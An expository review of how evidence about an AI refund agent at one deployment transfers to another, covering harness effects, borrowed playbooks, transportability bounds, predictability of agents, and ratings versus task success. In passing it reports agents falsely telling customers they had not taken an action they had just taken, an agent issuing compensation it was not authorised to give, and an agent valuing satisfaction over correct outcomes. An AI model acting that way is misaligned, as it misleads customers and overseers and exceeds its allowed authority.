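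In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue that tests of a model can't establish how a system built on it will behave, because behaviour also depends on the scaffold, users, tasks and oversight. In their example, two medical systems use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions, so testing the model alone can't distinguish them. One system passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

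The same researchers also tested three models under four scaffolds. Coders who didn't know which scaffold was in use rated 180 transcripts. One criterion, scored from 0 to 2, was how well the answers helped users check them. A scaffold designed to encourage this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. So a scaffold's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

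Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only model-level tests are cheap and comparable enough to use across the industry. They accept that such tests are useful for measuring capability, but deny that convenience makes them valid for claims about deployment. Their reply seems logically right, though it leaves open how much the software usually matters.

Some published gaps between harnesses are large. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports differences of 20 points or more for the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another.

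Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspect that chance and poor set-up explain part of such gaps. Most of the figures come from single runs, and in one earlier study a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same agent in the same harness also changed a median of 13%.

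There were exceptions. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others. Huyut's results are similar. Averaged over the four models, the set-ups differed only slightly, handling between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, but one model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the set-up, which took it from last place to first.

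A new harness is often harmless, but B can't infer that its own is harmless from an average over models or from the vendor's experience with a different model. Reweighting can't help, because every claim at B will go through the new software. Still, this is among the easiest to deal with of the differences that stop evidence from carrying over. If the agent decides from the file alone, B can run its own version on A's 1,000 audited claims, for which the auditors have already worked out the right answers.

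### Instructions written for another deployment

A might also offer B its playbook, a set of written instructions based on what went wrong at A. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether such playbooks help elsewhere. They had a strong model condense the lessons from records of repeated runs into short rules, then gave those rules unchanged to agents with other tasks, models or runtime limits.

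The best results came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where playbooks raised success by up to 23.6 points when the models always chose the most likely next word. But the gains could depend on how the models chose words. One playbook raised the smallest model's success by 6.9 points under that method, but lowered it by 16 points when the model chose words with a little randomness.

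On a customer-service benchmark covering airlines, shops and telecoms, Lin and colleagues tested 135 combinations of playbook, model and domain. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only one effect remained statistically significant, a gain of 9.7 points. The tests were too small to show that the other effects were zero. On average, a playbook did 1.72 points better in the domain it came from than in the other two.

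An instruction that works well in one domain can do harm in another. A playbook from the telecoms domain included a routine for handling complaints. In an airline task, this routine led the agent to issue a compensation certificate that the customer wasn't due, and success on the task fell from 62% to 12%. Lin and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, so it isn't typical. In three combinations, they also replaced the playbook with general advice of the same length, and success stayed close to its original level. The content of the playbooks, and not just the added text, seems to have lowered success.

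The last test concerned runtime limits. A playbook for web research came from runs in which the model could take in 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once. A different model with a limit of 128,000 tokens averaged 24.7 tool calls per question with the playbook, compared with 10.4 without it. It also repeated an identical search in 39.3% of runs with the playbook, up from 17.3%, and its accuracy didn't improve to match.

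Writing a new playbook from that model's own failures didn't solve the problem, and tool calls rose to 36.1. The models tested were mostly older and fairly small, so a current agent may follow borrowed instructions more sensibly. B still has to test A's playbook like any other change to the agent, and include its running costs in the test.

### The people who supply inputs and review outputs

Customers affect both the mix of cases and the facts that the file doesn't show, such as whether a claim is honest. Differences in their manner may matter less. Huyut made some customers impatient and ready to move their accounts, and told the agents that the bank was judging them on satisfaction and sales. The violation rate rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could easily be chance.

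Reviewers can change the outcome of an agent's decision. Suppose the agent at A gets 82% of claims right, and a supervisor corrects a third of its mistakes, raising the accuracy of the final decisions to 88%. If B has no supervisor, the expected accuracy there is 82%. This figure can be calculated from A's records only if they include the agent's original decisions, not just the final ones.

Giving the second deployment an equally good reviewer may not be enough, because the benefit of review depends on the kind of mistake. In one of Huyut's set-ups, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect, which cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. The share of unauthorised payments handled correctly rose from 68.8% to 87.5%, but the share of loan withdrawals handled correctly stayed at 66.7%, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days just as the agent had.

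The two deployments should also match in what reviewers read. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. A supervisor who read only the conversation would see a correct refusal, and would have to check the action log to catch the violation.

### The rules and costs that define a good outcome

A difference in costs is easy to correct for if A kept a count of each kind of mistake. Suppose the 120 mistakes in A's 1,000 audited claims were 80 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals. A wrong refusal costs either retailer $50 in lost business. A wrong approval costs A $30, so A's mistakes cost an average of $5.20 per claim. If B sells more expensive goods and loses $150 on each wrong approval, the same mistakes would cost B an average of $10 per claim.

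A difference in rules can be harder to correct for, because the agent reads the refund policy, so a new rule changes both the right answer and the agent's decision. If B refuses refunds after 14 days and A has no time limit, A's audit contains no evidence on whether the agent would miscount the days. Huyut's agents made this kind of mistake in all five set-ups.

The retailers may also record outcomes differently. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California reported how often the system disengaged, but each chose its own routes and conditions, so a low count didn't show that a car was safer. National crash reports lack the mileage needed to turn counts into rates. Similarly, B can learn little from A's 50 complaints a month without knowing the number of refusals and roughly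 how easy it is to complain.

### The period

Time matters because the other features change. Vendors update models, retailers rewrite policies, and customers learn what gets a claim approved. Definitions change too. California has since expanded its reporting rules for self-driving cars, so a change in the figures from one year to the next may come from the new rules rather than the cars.

If A's audit covers a whole year, B can correct for a seasonal difference by reweighting the old claims. But reweighting can't show how the agent handles a type of fraud that didn't exist at the time.

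Rules, review procedures and periods are also hard to adjust for statistically, because they usually don't vary within one audit. A's records show how the agent's success varies with the type and value of a claim. But every claim came in under the same refund policy, so the audit provides only one observation of that policy. *From Local to Global* (2019), which studies external validity with a natural experiment on fertility, makes the same distinction between features of individuals and features of their context. Adjusting for context becomes practical when there are many source settings. B would therefore learn more about how a stricter policy affects the agent from 100 claims at each of ten retailers than from 1,000 claims at A.

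### When two sound studies don't form a chain

B may have evidence from several sources, such as a vendor's benchmark score and A's study of its reviewers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains how to check whether such evidence can be combined. Reynolds calls an inference projectible when the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to a stated set of unobserved ones.

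Each study's record has five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. One study's conclusion can serve as the next study's starting point only if the two match on all five fields, or if separate evidence covers any mismatch. The fields must match in substance. For example, a model on its own is a different object from a model with a database and a reviewer.

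Two inferences can each be sound without supporting a conclusion that combines them. So even when the fields match, the studies' assumptions and effect modifiers must be compatible, and the combined conclusion must account for uncertainty and for any data or models the studies share. For example, twenty outputs from one version of a model don't count as evidence about twenty systems.

Reynolds gives two invented examples from legal research. In one, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant legal texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by an application that searches a legal database. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% miss rate doesn't justify expecting one bad memo in 1,000, because the application has to find the texts itself and the lawyers' catch rate covers only fabricated citations.

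But suppose the application's search misses a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow) in 20% of cases. The benchmark doesn't test searching, and the lawyers check only the citations they are given. So 200 of every 1,000 final memos are defective, even though both original findings are true. The findings can't be combined because the two studies measured different objects and different outcomes.

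Vendors advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations, on the grounds that the tools drew on trusted databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

In the other example, all five fields match. Several systems draft memos for the same requests, those with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes, and reviewers catch 90% of mistakes overall. The trouble is that high-scoring systems mostly omit authorities, which is hard to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which is easy to notice. With some illustrative numbers, the result can be a reversal:

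| | Defective drafts per 1,000 | Caught in review | Predicted to remain, at a 90% catch rate | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring system | 100 | 58 | 10 | 42 |
| Low-scoring system | 400 | 392 | 40 | 8 |

Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defective drafts, so the 90% catch rate is correct. But the system with the better benchmark score still produces five times as many defective final memos as the other system.

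The prediction would be safe if, once we knew whether a draft was defective, the system's benchmark score didn't help predict the memo's outcome after review. Reynolds writes this condition as P(Z | D, B) = P(Z | D), where Z is the final outcome, D is whether the draft is defective and B is the benchmark score. The condition fails here because reviewers are more likely to let a defective draft through when it comes from a high-scoring system.

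Reynolds acknowledges that the line between the two kinds of failure depends on how specifically the studies describe their outcomes. If the records had listed omissions and inventions separately, the mismatch would have been visible. B should therefore ask A for results by type of mistake, not just an average. In one data set Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one point, while scores on individual questions changed by almost seven.

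### The objection that no two deployments ever match

Only differences that affect the outcome can prevent findings at A from applying to B. If every difference counted, A's audit couldn't even support a prediction about A next month. Evaluators at B can use a selection diagram to decide, as Bareinboim and Pearl put it, "whether commonalities override differences".

It is hard for B's managers to know which differences between the deployments affect the outcome. A's records can help only with features that varied at A, and a comparison that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Before B's managers treat a difference as harmless, they should ask how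 large an effect the comparison could have missed and whether an effect of that size would change their decision.

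## What can be concluded when the conditions are not met

When no transport formula exists, or A's evidence leaves out some kinds of claim that B receives, B can't calculate a single figure for its own deployment. It can often calculate a range instead, and the true value lies within the bounds of that range if the stated assumptions hold. Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision.

### Cases that the source never covered

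Suppose 30% of B's claims concern made-to-measure goods, which A never sold, and the agent gets 90% of B's other claims right. Those contribute 0.7 × 90%, or 63 percentage points, to the agent's success rate at B. The made-to-measure claims add nothing if the agent gets them all wrong and 30 points if it gets them all right, so its success rate at B is between 63% and 93%.

The range is as wide as the share of unfamiliar claims, so auditing more claims at A won't narrow it. Sampling error matters much less. If the 90% could be off by 2 points either way, the range widens only to about 62% to 94%.

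B's staff get 93% of claims right, so the agent could at best match them, and B has no reason to replace them. If the staff got 80% right, the range wouldn't show whether the agent was more accurate. B could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the agent does no better on unfamiliar claims than on familiar ones, which lowers the upper limit to 90%. But that assumption could easily be false, because if B never refunds made-to-measure goods, claims for them may be the easiest to decide.

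Unfamiliar cases can also make it unclear which of two agents is better. With B's mix of routine and disputed claims, A's agent had an expected success rate of 74% and the challenger 82%. If 3% of B's claims are unfamiliar, A's agent can reach at most 74.8%, while the challenger gets at least 79.5%, so B can safely drop A's agent. If 10% are unfamiliar, the ranges overlap. An 8-point lead is conclusive only if the unfamiliar share is below about 7.4%.

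Similar bounds apply when the source covers the right cases but not the right decisions. James Robins and Charles Manski derived them around 1990, and Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, explain the idea simply. If a case would have received decision x anyway, forcing x on it changes nothing. The other cases could turn out in any way at all. In symbols:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

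Of the 100 claims that looked identical on file at A, the staff, who could hear the callers, approved 80, and 76 of those were genuine. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 they refused could also be genuine. If an agent approves all 100, between 76% and 96% of its approvals will therefore be genuine. The true figure is 80%. B would get 95% by copying the staff's record, and it can't tell from the range that this is wrong, because 95% also lies within it. But B can see that the figure could be much lower.

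### Partial transportability

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) combine bounds with selection diagrams. They ask how often a predictor could be wrong in any target consistent with both the source data and the diagram. If the data and the diagram imply an upper limit on its error, the error is partially transportable.

When variables have only a few values, hidden causes can affect the outcome in only a few ways, however many forms those causes take, so it is possible to search for the worst target. If a refund claim is either approved or refused, and the outcome is either good or bad, there are four types of claim: those that end well either way, those that end badly either way, those that end well only if approved, and those that end well only if refused. The method tries different shares of these types in each setting. It keeps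 the combinations that reproduce the source data and that agree across settings wherever the diagram shows a shared mechanism, then finds the one with the highest error. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues approximate this search with neural networks.

In one of their examples, an outcome depends on ten recorded causes and a hidden one. Another recorded variable, which we can call the tag, nearly always reveals the hidden cause in both sources. They compare three predictors:

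| What the predictor uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the tag | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

In this target the tag is random, so the predictor that relies on it does little better than a coin toss. The error can be higher in other targets, because the diagram allows the tag's mechanism to change in any way, including one that makes the tag misleading. The search found a target with an error of about 90%. A refund agent could have the same weakness. Suppose A's warehouse puts a red label on parcels that came back damaged, and B's puts one on parcels that passed inspection. An agent that had learned to trust the label at A would do very well there but very badly at B.

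The predictor that uses a consequence of the outcome does well in every target the diagram allows, because the mechanism that produces that consequence is the same everywhere. Some methods for building robust predictors use only the causes of an outcome. In this example, using only the causes would raise the error from about 4% to 20%.

A low error in the sources is also a poor guide to the worst-case error in the target. In another example, a predictor is wrong 11% of the time in one source and 6% in the other. Because the target shares one mechanism with each source, the predictor's error in the target is at most about 18%. The predictor with the tag had a lower error in its sources, but its worst-case error in the target was much higher.

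Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested whether image classifiers could tell if a handwritten digit was five or more. The digit's colour agreed with the right answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. If the link between colour and answer can change, a classifier trained in the ordinary way has a worst-case error of about 95%. Two methods meant to make classifiers more robust had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, still worse than guessing. A procedure that repeatedly finds the worst possible target and retrains on it reduced the error to about 25%, the theoretical optimum. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because only their procedure used the diagram, which showed that the colour was unreliable.

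All these guarantees depend on the diagram being correct. If B's managers wrongly assume that the two retailers share a mechanism, the true error can exceed the calculated limit.

### Predicting an agent's choices from its past behaviour

So far, B could find out what the agent would decide by reading A's logs or running the agent on sample claims. But some situations are too rare, dangerous or complicated to stage in a test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in such situations from its behaviour elsewhere.

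The analysis treats the agent as if it had an internal causal model of the world and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1 for how well things turn out by the agent's standards. The analysis assumes only that the agent's behaviour fits such a model, not that its software contains one.

An agent is grounded in a setting if its internal model assigns the right probabilities to the outcomes of each decision there. This might be reasonable to assume of an agent that learned by trial and error in that setting. A grounded agent can still be wrong about why those outcomes occur, which makes its behaviour elsewhere hard to predict.

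The observer knows how often each outcome followed each decision in the source setting, but can't look inside the agent. The agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the observations, some other decision is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

The observations must include each possible decision at least occasionally in every kind of situation. If an agent always refuses claims without a photograph, the observations provide no evidence of what would happen if it approved one.

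### Two internal models that fit the same observations

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the records don't show which type a patient is. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

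The table shows which treatments work for each type under two possible internal models, first as things stand and then with blood pressure fixed.

| Patient type | Usual level | Works now | Works at level 1, by model 1 | Works at level 1, by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Only treatment 1 | Neither | Only treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Only treatment 0 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |
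| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |

Both models reproduce everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which one the AI has. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, and differ only on the other three types, which nobody has observed at level 1. Under model 1, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under model 2, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%, so it would choose treatment 0.

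The bounds follow from the same reasoning as for the 100 refund claims. Without the second drug, 0.4 of patients are at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so if everyone were at level 1, it would work for between 0.4 and 1.0 of all patients, depending on how many of the others it worked for. Treatment 0 works for half of those already at level 1, so its bounds are 0.2 and 0.8.

The worst case for treatment 1 is its lower limit minus the upper limit for treatment 0, an advantage of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so as far as the observer can tell, either treatment could be the worse one by the AI's own standards. Without any observations, both worst cases would be −1, so observing the AI's behaviour has narrowed the range, but not enough to determine which treatment is better by those standards.

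### When a decision can be ruled out

Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this calculation to any case where someone fixes variables at known values. Let p be the share of source cases in which the agent faced the situation of interest and the variables already had their new values. Let g be p multiplied by the average utility of a decision in those cases, and let q be the share of all cases in which the variables had other values. The expected utility of the decision in the new setting then lies between

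g / (p + q) and (g + q) / (p + q)

The observer can rule out a decision exactly when its upper limit is below another decision's lower limit. If the limits overlap, there are always two internal models that fit the observations but rank the decisions differently, as in the medical example.

The theorem's usefulness depends largely on the share q. Suppose B will require a photograph with every claim of a certain kind. When such claims came with a photograph at A, approving them turned out well 80% of the time and refusing them 30%. If 90% of the claims at A had a photograph, the utility of approving is at least 0.72 and that of refusing at most 0.37, so B can be sure the agent won't refuse them all. If only 40% had one, the limits are 0.32 and 0.72, and B can't tell whether it will. B can be sure only when the share is above two-thirds.

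Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several settings, where different experiments fixed different variables. The observer can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across these settings, so additional settings can narrow the range. For example, if A had run a month-long trial in which every customer had to send a photograph, B could use the results directly.

Theorem 3 is the most pessimistic result. If the agent learns that the mechanisms behind some variables have changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the source data are. This would happen if a refund agent were told only that "B's customers are different", because the agent could imagine any difference.

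By Theorem 4, data from the new setting help, for example when the observer and the agent both know how common each kind of input is there. In the medical example, the AI might move to an older population in which 90% of patients are at level 1, compared with 40% before. For patients at that level, the worst case for treatment 1 improves from −1 to −0.55, but the worst case for treatment 0 stays at −1. Theorem 4 gives only a sufficient condition, so an agent may be predictable even when the condition is not met.

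Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its decisions, even if nothing about the deployment changes. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, such as another gender. If the agent's decisions give people in one group an average utility of 0.7, its belief about the effect of changing their group could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always has a width of 1, so we can't tell from the agent's decisions whether it considers them fair by this standard.

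### When the assumptions about the agent fail

These results assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about the source, maximizes utility and pursues the goal that the observer measured. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption in turn.

If the agent's probability for any event in the source can be wrong by up to 0.1, the worst cases in the medical example fall from −0.4 to about −0.55 and from −0.8 to about −0.88. The paper's figures come from sampling possible beliefs at random, which can miss the extremes. Working directly from the formulas gives −0.6 and −0.9.

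An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by some margin, the observer must find a gap larger than that margin. In the photograph example, the gap between approving and refusing was at least 0.72 − 0.37 = 0.35, which is enough if the margin is 0.2 but not if it is 0.4.

The assumption about the agent's goal may be the hardest to defend. A refund agent whose training rewarded it for satisfied customers might value satisfaction more than correct decisions. Correct decisions usually satisfy customers, but not when a customer makes a false claim. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when the measured outcome is good, the agent's own measure is also good at least 90% of the time. Under this assumption, the worst cases in the medical example become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures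 are related, both worst cases fall to −1.

| What the observer assumes in the medical example | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent's goal agrees with good outcomes 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown change in the mechanism behind blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

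Other knowledge can tighten the bounds. Suppose the association between blood pressure and the outcome were due only to blood pressure's own effect and another recorded variable, such as the patient's age. The observer would then learn more from the patients already at level 1.

Bellot and colleagues list further limitations. The bounds may be unreliable where outcomes feed back into their own causes. They are also calculated as if the observed frequencies were exact, so small samples need extra caution. The theory doesn't fit an agent trained never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. Observers could instead ask a language model what it would do, but its answer may not match its behaviour.

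Dong and colleagues found that wording alone can change the choices of today's agents, so it is doubtful that these agents have a single internal model. An agent may act on one set of beliefs when it reads A's claim forms and on another when it reads B's. The bounds would then be too narrow, so failing to rule out a decision under these assumptions is more dependable than ruling one out.

### A predictable choice can still be a bad one

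Being able to predict an agent's choices doesn't show that they are good. If an agent refuses every claim over $500, its decisions on those claims are completely predictable but may still be very bad.

In the medical example, suppose an observer somehow discovers which internal model the AI has. The choice is then easy to predict, but how well it turns out depends on how patients actually respond:

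| | Patients respond as in model 1 | Patients respond as in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has model 1 and chooses treatment 1 | 80% do well | 40% do well |
| The AI has model 2 and chooses treatment 0 | 20% do well | 80% do well |

An AI that was entirely right about its old patients can therefore choose the worse treatment for its new ones. Someone who read the AI's internal model could determine what it will do, but not whether the model is true.

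If Theorem 1 rules out a decision in every causal model that fits the observations, that decision really is worse than some alternative, provided the agent's goal is the one the observer measured. This is because the real world is one of those models. But it doesn't make the agent's actual choice a good one. If a refund agent can approve, refuse or ask for a photograph, ruling out refusal leaves two options, and one of them may still be a costly mistake. And if the agent wants satisfied customers, an observer might correctly predict that it will approve a doubtful claim, but the retailer would still lose money.

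### Discarding options before a trial

Bounds can also save B from testing options that are certain to be worse than another. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses an action, sees the reward and tries to find the best action without wasting too many turns on the others. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time.

Copying the best action from another setting can be a mistake, as it would be for B to copy A's choice of agent. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) gives a medical example in which giving heart patients a drug is better in Houston, but withholding it is better in Boston, where an unrecorded trait is more common.

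Park and Lee's method instead uses the source data to calculate a range for the reward of each action in the target. It discards an action if its highest possible reward is less than the lowest possible reward of another available action. An example in the 2026 paper has two settings, each of which can be on or off. An experiment in the source controlled only setting 2, and whatever normally determines setting 1 may differ in the target.

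| What the action fixes | Least possible reward | True reward | Greatest possible reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 2 off | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | Keep |
| Setting 2 on | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | Keep |
| Setting 1 off, setting 2 off | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1 | Keep |
| Setting 1 off, setting 2 on | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.79 | Discard |
| Setting 1 on, setting 2 off | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 | Keep |
| Setting 1 on, setting 2 on | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.80 | Discard |

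Turning setting 1 on and setting 2 off is certain to earn at least 0.83, so two actions can be ruled out before anyone tries them in the target. Turning on setting 2 alone is also a poor action, but it can't be ruled out, because it leaves setting 1 to whatever determines it in the target, and the source data don't limit how that happens.

An action that nobody can take in the target deployment may still be informative. Adding options can't lower the best achievable reward, so the best reward with extra options is an upper limit on the reward from the options that are available. In another example, this lowers the upper limit for one action from 0.81 to 0.77.

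After discarding the actions it can rule out, the method tries each remaining action once. It then keeps choosing the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which combines the average reward so far with an allowance for uncertainty and is capped at the upper limit from the source data. If an action's upper limit is below the true reward of the best action, the expected number of times the method tries it is at most two. For other inferior actions, the expected number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

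How much this helps in practice is less clear. The 2025 paper reported that in three simulated tasks, the method cut regret to between 37% and 55% of its level without the source data. In 2026, Park and Lee revised the method and replaced those measurements. They also acknowledged that the original result for one task hadn't shown that the extra ceiling caused the improvement. The guarantees assume a correct causal diagram and exact source probabilities, but a retailer would have to estimate them.

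For B, the actions could be different agents or different refund policies. If 3% of claims are unfamiliar, for example, B could leave A's agent out of a trial and use the whole trial to compare the challenger with B's own staff.

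## User reviews and satisfaction ratings

Before B's managers pay for a trial, they will probably look at what A's customers think of the agent. Suppose 5% of the customers whose claims it decided have left a review, and 90% of those reviewers approve of it. That approval rate could be a poor guide to the quality of the agent's decisions at B, because the other 95% of customers may feel differently, customers can't see everything that makes a refund decision right or wrong, and an agent that suits A's reviewers may not suit B.

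### Who chooses to review

If all the silent customers disapprove, the approval rate among all of A's customers is 5% × 90%, or 4.5%. If they all approve, it is 99.5%. As with the bounds for unfamiliar claims, the range is as wide as the share of silent customers.

To narrow it, B needs to know how satisfaction affects the decision to review. This is hard to study because researchers seldom know what customers who don't leave reviews think. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had this information from a hotel group that surveyed guests privately and also hosted public reviews. Among 389,789 surveyed guests, about 5% rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower, but these guests wrote 10% of the unprompted reviews. Guests who gave a 7 or 8 reviewed at little more than half the average rate. Very satisfied guests also reviewed more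 often than average, and because there were so many of them, the public average was about 4.5 stars instead of 4.4.

The hotel group also asked a random quarter of these guests to post a review. Karaman's estimates imply that a guest who rated a stay 1 out of 10 was about six times as likely to post an unprompted review as one who rated it 7. Among guests who were asked, the ratio was about 1.6. Asking therefore made the mix of reviews more representative, although the average stayed about 0.1 stars too high. But only about 2% of guests answered the private survey, so these data leave out most of the guests who didn't post a review.

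Airbnb guests who needed an incentive to leave a review were less satisfied than those who reviewed without one. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed an experiment on guests who hadn't reviewed a newly listed home within about nine days. Offering a $25 coupon raised the share who left a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. These figures imply that the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. They were also less informative, because the guests who left them tended to have had worse stays than ordinary reviewers who gave the same number of stars.

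Unlike the hotel group's unhappiest guests, eBay buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, according to Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) in *Learning from Online Ratings*. Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, give a method for correcting the bias from silent traders on sites where both sides of a trade can rate each other. A refund agent doesn't rate its customers, so B can't use that method directly.

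Evidence about users of AI is thinner. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, compared respondents who finished it with those who stopped partway. Daily users made up 81% of those who finished and 29% of those who didn't. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But only 20 people in the second group had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

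*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenHands, a coding agent that asked users for a star rating each time it finished a piece of work. Users rated only about 5% of interactions. They sent more messages in the rated sessions, but those sessions otherwise looked much like the unrated ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to fill in the missing ratings, which narrowed their margins of error by about 40%. This method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, so it reduces random error but doesn't correct for self-selection.

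What B can conclude depends on how strong it thinks the self-selection is. In the hotel data, very dissatisfied guests were about twice as likely as other guests to post an unprompted review. Suppose the review rates of A's satisfied and dissatisfied customers differ by at most a factor of two, in either direction. The 90% approval among reviewers then implies between 82% and 95% among all customers:

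| Largest difference in review rates | Approval among all A's customers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Factor of 2 | 82% to 95% |
| Factor of 6 | 60% to 98% |
| No limit | 4.5% to 99.5% |

Research on self-selection can greatly narrow the range, but only if B assumes that people who have just received a refund decision behave roughly like hotel guests.

### What a reviewer can observe

Even if every customer left a review, the ratings might be weak evidence of whether the agent's decisions were right. A customer usually knows whether the claim was honest and whether the money arrived, but not how the refund policy applies or what the agent entered in A's records.

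*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how closely satisfaction follows success, using airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench with simulated customers. Software determined whether the agent had done the task correctly, mainly from the final state of the database. Three people independently rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7 without knowing which had succeeded. Their ratings agreed well, so they weren't just noise.

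The ratings were almost unrelated to success, with a correlation of −0.147. Raters gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or more, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). It failed in 57.3% of the whole sample, so highly rated conversations were no more likely to have succeeded. Ratings of the agent's respect, clarity and helpfulness, and of whether the rater would return, were no better at predicting success. The sample of 150 conversations is small, but a correlation this low makes a strong positive relationship very unlikely.

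Bodhwani and colleagues also made 12 versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping its instructions and tools the same. They crippled four of the versions by limiting the length of replies, the number of steps or the tolerance for errors. Five of the 12 show the pattern:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Average human rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 4.15 |
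| Slightly more random word choice | 68% | 3.24 |
| At most six steps per conversation | 0% | 4.64 |
| Very short replies | 20% | 2.94 |
| Even shorter replies, stops at first error | 0% | 2.69 |

The version limited to six steps never completed a task, yet it received a higher rating than all but one of the eight working versions. Each of its messages seemed helpful, and the conversation ended before the agent did anything. The other three impaired agents received the three lowest ratings, probably because their replies were visibly cut short, which raters can notice more easily than a refund that was never issued.

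A larger comparison covered 25 agents made from 14 models. A language model that saw only the conversation gave the ratings instead of humans. An agent built on Qwen3-32B averaged 5.60 and one built on GPT-5.4 averaged 5.56, although the Qwen agent completed 37% of its tasks and the GPT-5.4 agent completed 77%. Bodhwani and colleagues compared satisfaction with task success by putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. Satisfaction exceeded success by 0.40 for the Qwen agent, but the two were within about 0.04 of each other for the strongest agents.

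Average satisfaction still has some use for comparing agents. In the published averages for the 25 agents, the stand-in's ratings and success have a rank correlation of about 0.84, mainly because the weakest agents were also unpleasant to deal with. A very low average may therefore be a good reason to reject an agent, but B can't tell from a high average whether the agent gets 40% or 80% of its decisions right.

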